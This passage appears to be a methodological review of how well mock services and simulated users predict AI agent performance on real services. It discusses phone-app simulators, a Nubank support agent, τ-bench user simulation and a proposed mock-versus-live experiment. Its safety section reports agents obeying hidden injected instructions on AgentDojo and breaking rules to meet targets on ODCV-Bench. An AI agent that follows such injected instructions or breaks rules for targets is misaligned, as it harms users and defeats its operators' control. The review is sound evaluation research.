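One of their examples shows how a simulator can reward the wrong behaviour. In the Chinese app Meituan, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" only opens a confirmation. A simulator built by a different method switched the setting off immediately, and a check of the final value passed. An agent that stopped after one tap would therefore pass in the simulator but fail on the phone. A mock of an office service could have the same fault. In Google Drive, transferring a file between personal accounts takes effect only once the new owner accepts. A mock that completed the transfer immediately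 would pass an agent that never told the new owner to accept.

These studies are only indirect evidence about email and calendar work. The agents worked by reading screens and tapping, so some of their difficulties on a real phone would be visual, and an agent using commands doesn't face those. But real office accounts hold years of messages and other people's changes, which may matter more in office work than in a short phone task.

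### A bound on the effect of missing pages

Simulated apps usually leave out parts of the product. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this matters in their 17 simulated phone apps, which cover 557 tasks. Pages that no task needs show only the notice "page under development". This notice could prompt a lost agent to turn back, whereas a real page might lead it further astray.

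The researchers examined 654 runs by three agents on six of the apps. In 28 of them (4.3%), the agent reached such a page and still passed. The share was 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.3% for GPT-5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat the overall figure as a pessimistic upper bound because they attribute each pass to the notice, even though the agent might have recovered without it.

These percentages are shares of all runs, not of successful runs, although the paper in one place describes the 4.3% as a share of "measured success". GPT-5 passed 33.4% of the full benchmark. If its pass rate was similar on these six apps, more than a fifth of its successful runs included a visit to an unfinished page.

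Feng and colleagues conclude that building the missing pages would shift accuracy by at most a few points. Their count supports this only for successes that might become failures if the pages were built. It leaves out any runs that failed because a sensible route led through an unfinished page. The researchers built several valid routes for each task, which makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. The bound also doesn't account for advertisements, slow loading, personalised content or the long histories of real accounts, which the simulated apps lack.

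Developers of an office mock could do a fuller version of this check by counting the passes and failures among runs in which an agent called a missing endpoint. These counts would be upper limits on how many passes and failures the missing endpoints could have caused.

### Ranking versions of a bank's support agent

A simulator with inaccurate scores can still be useful if it puts agents in the right order. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, using four versions of its card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. For each version, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones, in which language models played the customer and wrote the tools' responses. Another language model scored both sets for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a new card.

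The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. For the ordering, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five of the six pairs among the four versions were in the same order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orderings reverse at most one pair, so a random ordering would do at least this well 17% of the time.

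The scores themselves were less accurate. For the worst version, the simulated and real failure scores differed by about 12 points. A simpler simulator, which gave the language models less structure to follow, also got the order wrong, ranking the best version last. Whether a simulator preserves the order therefore depends on how well it is made. OpenAI's deployment simulations also predicted the direction of large changes better than the exact rates.

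Nubank also tested two of its choices on real customers. The first, a new card-management agent developed with the simulator, raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 4.9 points and raised a satisfaction score by 36.7 points. But the live test compared it with the old card-delivery agent, while the simulations had compared versions of the new agent with one another. The result shows that the new agent was better than the old one, but it doesn't show whether the simulator had picked the best version.

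The second choice was to switch models, from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3.5-122B. In simulation, Qwen left fewer conversations incomplete but failed far more often at retrieving a card's status (35.2% against 2.4%), so the developers revised its prompt before the live test. The share of self-service sessions then rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This comes closer to testing whether the simulation is a good guide to such choices. However, the bank doesn't report live results for the candidates it rejected, so we can't tell whether any of them would have done better.

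For office agents, the study mainly supports using simulation to discard weak versions before trying the rest on real accounts. It provides little evidence about whether a calendar would contain the right meetings after an agent had edited it. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated tools do not test the real systems' behaviour, delays, stored data or side effects.

### Simulated users and real people

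The cleanest comparison changes the user instead of the backend. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent (GPT-5.2), database and scoring rule stayed the same.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when a model did. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. These models tended to give all the details at the start and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models trained specifically to imitate users made the agent look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complex instructions rather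 than to greater realism.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on τ-bench's retail tasks with people from four countries. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

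The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also disagreed with the automatic grader. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Some of these judgements are probably wrong, because a customer may not notice an incorrect change in the database. Others reflect real differences between what the user and the grader count as success, as when an agent correctly explains why policy forbids a request. So even a perfect mock, which would reproduce the grader's verdict, might not reproduce the user's.

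The 14-point gap doesn't apply directly to tasks where an agent receives one instruction and works alone. It is more relevant when an agent has to negotiate. A simulated colleague who promptly answers every message with a complete list of free hours makes scheduling easier than a real one who replies "mornings are bad" two days later. Benchmark instructions also make tasks easier, because they include details that people often leave out of their requests.

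### Do realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour?

Li, Fung and colleagues classify 34 of 40 agent safety benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that agents use real or structured tool interfaces in isolation. Another four run real tools in containers, one uses live systems, and one, ToolEmu, is emulated. They conclude that benchmarks in more realistic environments consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour. In their main example, the rate was 23.9% in ToolEmu, while agents in OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark with a shell, a browser and messaging, acted unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity for harm.

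If realism caused this gap, mock services would make agents look safer than they are. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways:

| | ToolEmu | OpenAgentSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2026 |
| Test cases | 144 | 356 |
| Tools | 311, simulated by GPT-4 | Real shell, Python, browser and messaging |
| Scoring | Language-model judge | Fixed rules and a language-model judge |
| Reported figure | The safest agent's failure rate | A range across agents |

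The comparison also sets the safest agent in one benchmark against every agent in the other. Comparing the lowest rate in each, 23.9% and 50%, is fairer and still leaves a large gap. Correcting for ToolEmu's false alarms would widen it. The gap is therefore real, but differences in tasks, tools and models could explain it as well as the realism of the environment.

Li, Fung and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, in which they ran the same 12 models on several benchmarks. Two of these test whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an agent. On AgentDojo, which the researchers class as containerised, the attacks succeeded 40–100% of the time, depending on the model. On InjecAgent, which is sandboxed, the attacks never succeeded against ten of the 12 models. The choice of models can't explain this difference, but the attacks and tasks could, because they also differ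 between the two benchmarks.

Results can also differ widely between two benchmarks with the same level of realism. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case. It misbehaved in only 12% of runs on ODCV-Bench, which is also containerised but tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The kind of risk evidently matters at least as much as the environment. The model rankings from all four benchmarks in the experiment agreed no better than chance.

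A realistic environment could still raise unsafe rates by making agents more able to do harm. The researchers mention agents that seem safe only because they can't complete an attack. ClawsBench's uninstructed agents looked safe for a similar reason, although the backend never changed. A tester who finds more harm on a live service would therefore need to check whether the agent also completed more ordinary tasks there.

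### An experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the backend, a tester would run the same tasks on a mock and on the real service, with the same agent, harness, instructions, time limits and seed state. Because the real service generates its own identifiers, the tester should fill the real account first and then copy its records, including their identifiers, into the mock. This also avoids using email addresses that belong to someone else. The mock's clock must show today's date, because the live service runs on it. The grader should read both accounts in the same way, through the API.

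Suppose one agent attempts 100 tasks once on each backend. It passes 60 on the mock, 50 on the live service and 45 on both.

| | Passes live | Fails live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the mock | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails on the mock | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Let b be the number of tasks that the agent passes only on the mock (15), c the number it passes only live (5), and n the number of tasks (100). Then

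average difference = (b − c)/n = 10 points

disagreement = (b + c)/n = 20%

The agent's average scores on the mock and the live service differ by 10 points, but its result changes on 20 tasks. Subtracting 10 points from the mock score is enough to estimate how often the agent will succeed on the live service. Deciding which jobs to give it requires looking at the changed results, because the agent failed a quarter of the tasks on the live service that it had passed on the mock.

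The margin of error for the average difference is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The margin of error is about 8.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 1.5 to 18.5 points. With separate sets of 100 tasks for each backend, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to show that the backends differ.

Repeated trials are needed because an agent's results also vary between trials of the same task. If an agent passes a task half the time, two trials on the same backend will differ half the time. Running forty such tasks once on each backend would therefore produce about 20 disagreements even if the mock were perfect. The tester should run each task several times on each backend and compare the pass rates. If a task passes all five trials on the mock and none on the live service, the backend is very probably the cause. Trials should alternate between the backends on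 the same days so that a change in the live service isn't mistaken for an effect of the mock.

Checking whether a mock ranks agents in the same order as the live service requires testing several agents, and the result should be reported separately from the change in average score. If every agent loses 10 points on the live service, the mock's average is too high but its ranking is right. If one agent falls from 60% to 50% and another from 55% to 53%, the mock ranks the wrong agent first. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared rankings of the same systems through an API and through a chat interface on nine question-answering benchmarks. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.52 but ranged from 0.07 to 0.96. Some of the low values may come from systems with nearly equal scores, whose order is mostly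 chance.

A live test is still needed even when two simulators agree on how agents rank. *OccuBench* (2026) uses language models to simulate workplaces, and two of its simulators agreed on the order of 24 of 28 pairs of agents. A third, GPT-5.2, invented rooms and left a person out of a staff list, which caused agents with the right plan to fail. The agreement between the first two suggests that neither made errors like these often, but they could still share other errors that a real service would expose.

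The tester would then read the logs of tasks whose results differ between the mock and the live service. Tasks that pass only on the mock may involve rate limits or a confirmation step that the mock lacks, and tasks that pass only live may need an endpoint that the mock doesn't have. Adding features such as rate limits to the mock one at a time would show how much of the gap each explains. Removing features would answer the question that ClawsBench leaves open about simpler mocks, and would need no live accounts.

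Running 100 tasks live with six agents and five trials per task would take 3,000 trials. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues recommend making broad comparisons in simulation, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. The same approach would work for live accounts if the tester chooses the tasks without looking at the mock's results. In the example, a tester who repeated only the 60 tasks that passed on the mock would find the 15 that fail live but miss the five that pass only live, and would put the agent's live success rate at 45% instead of 50%.
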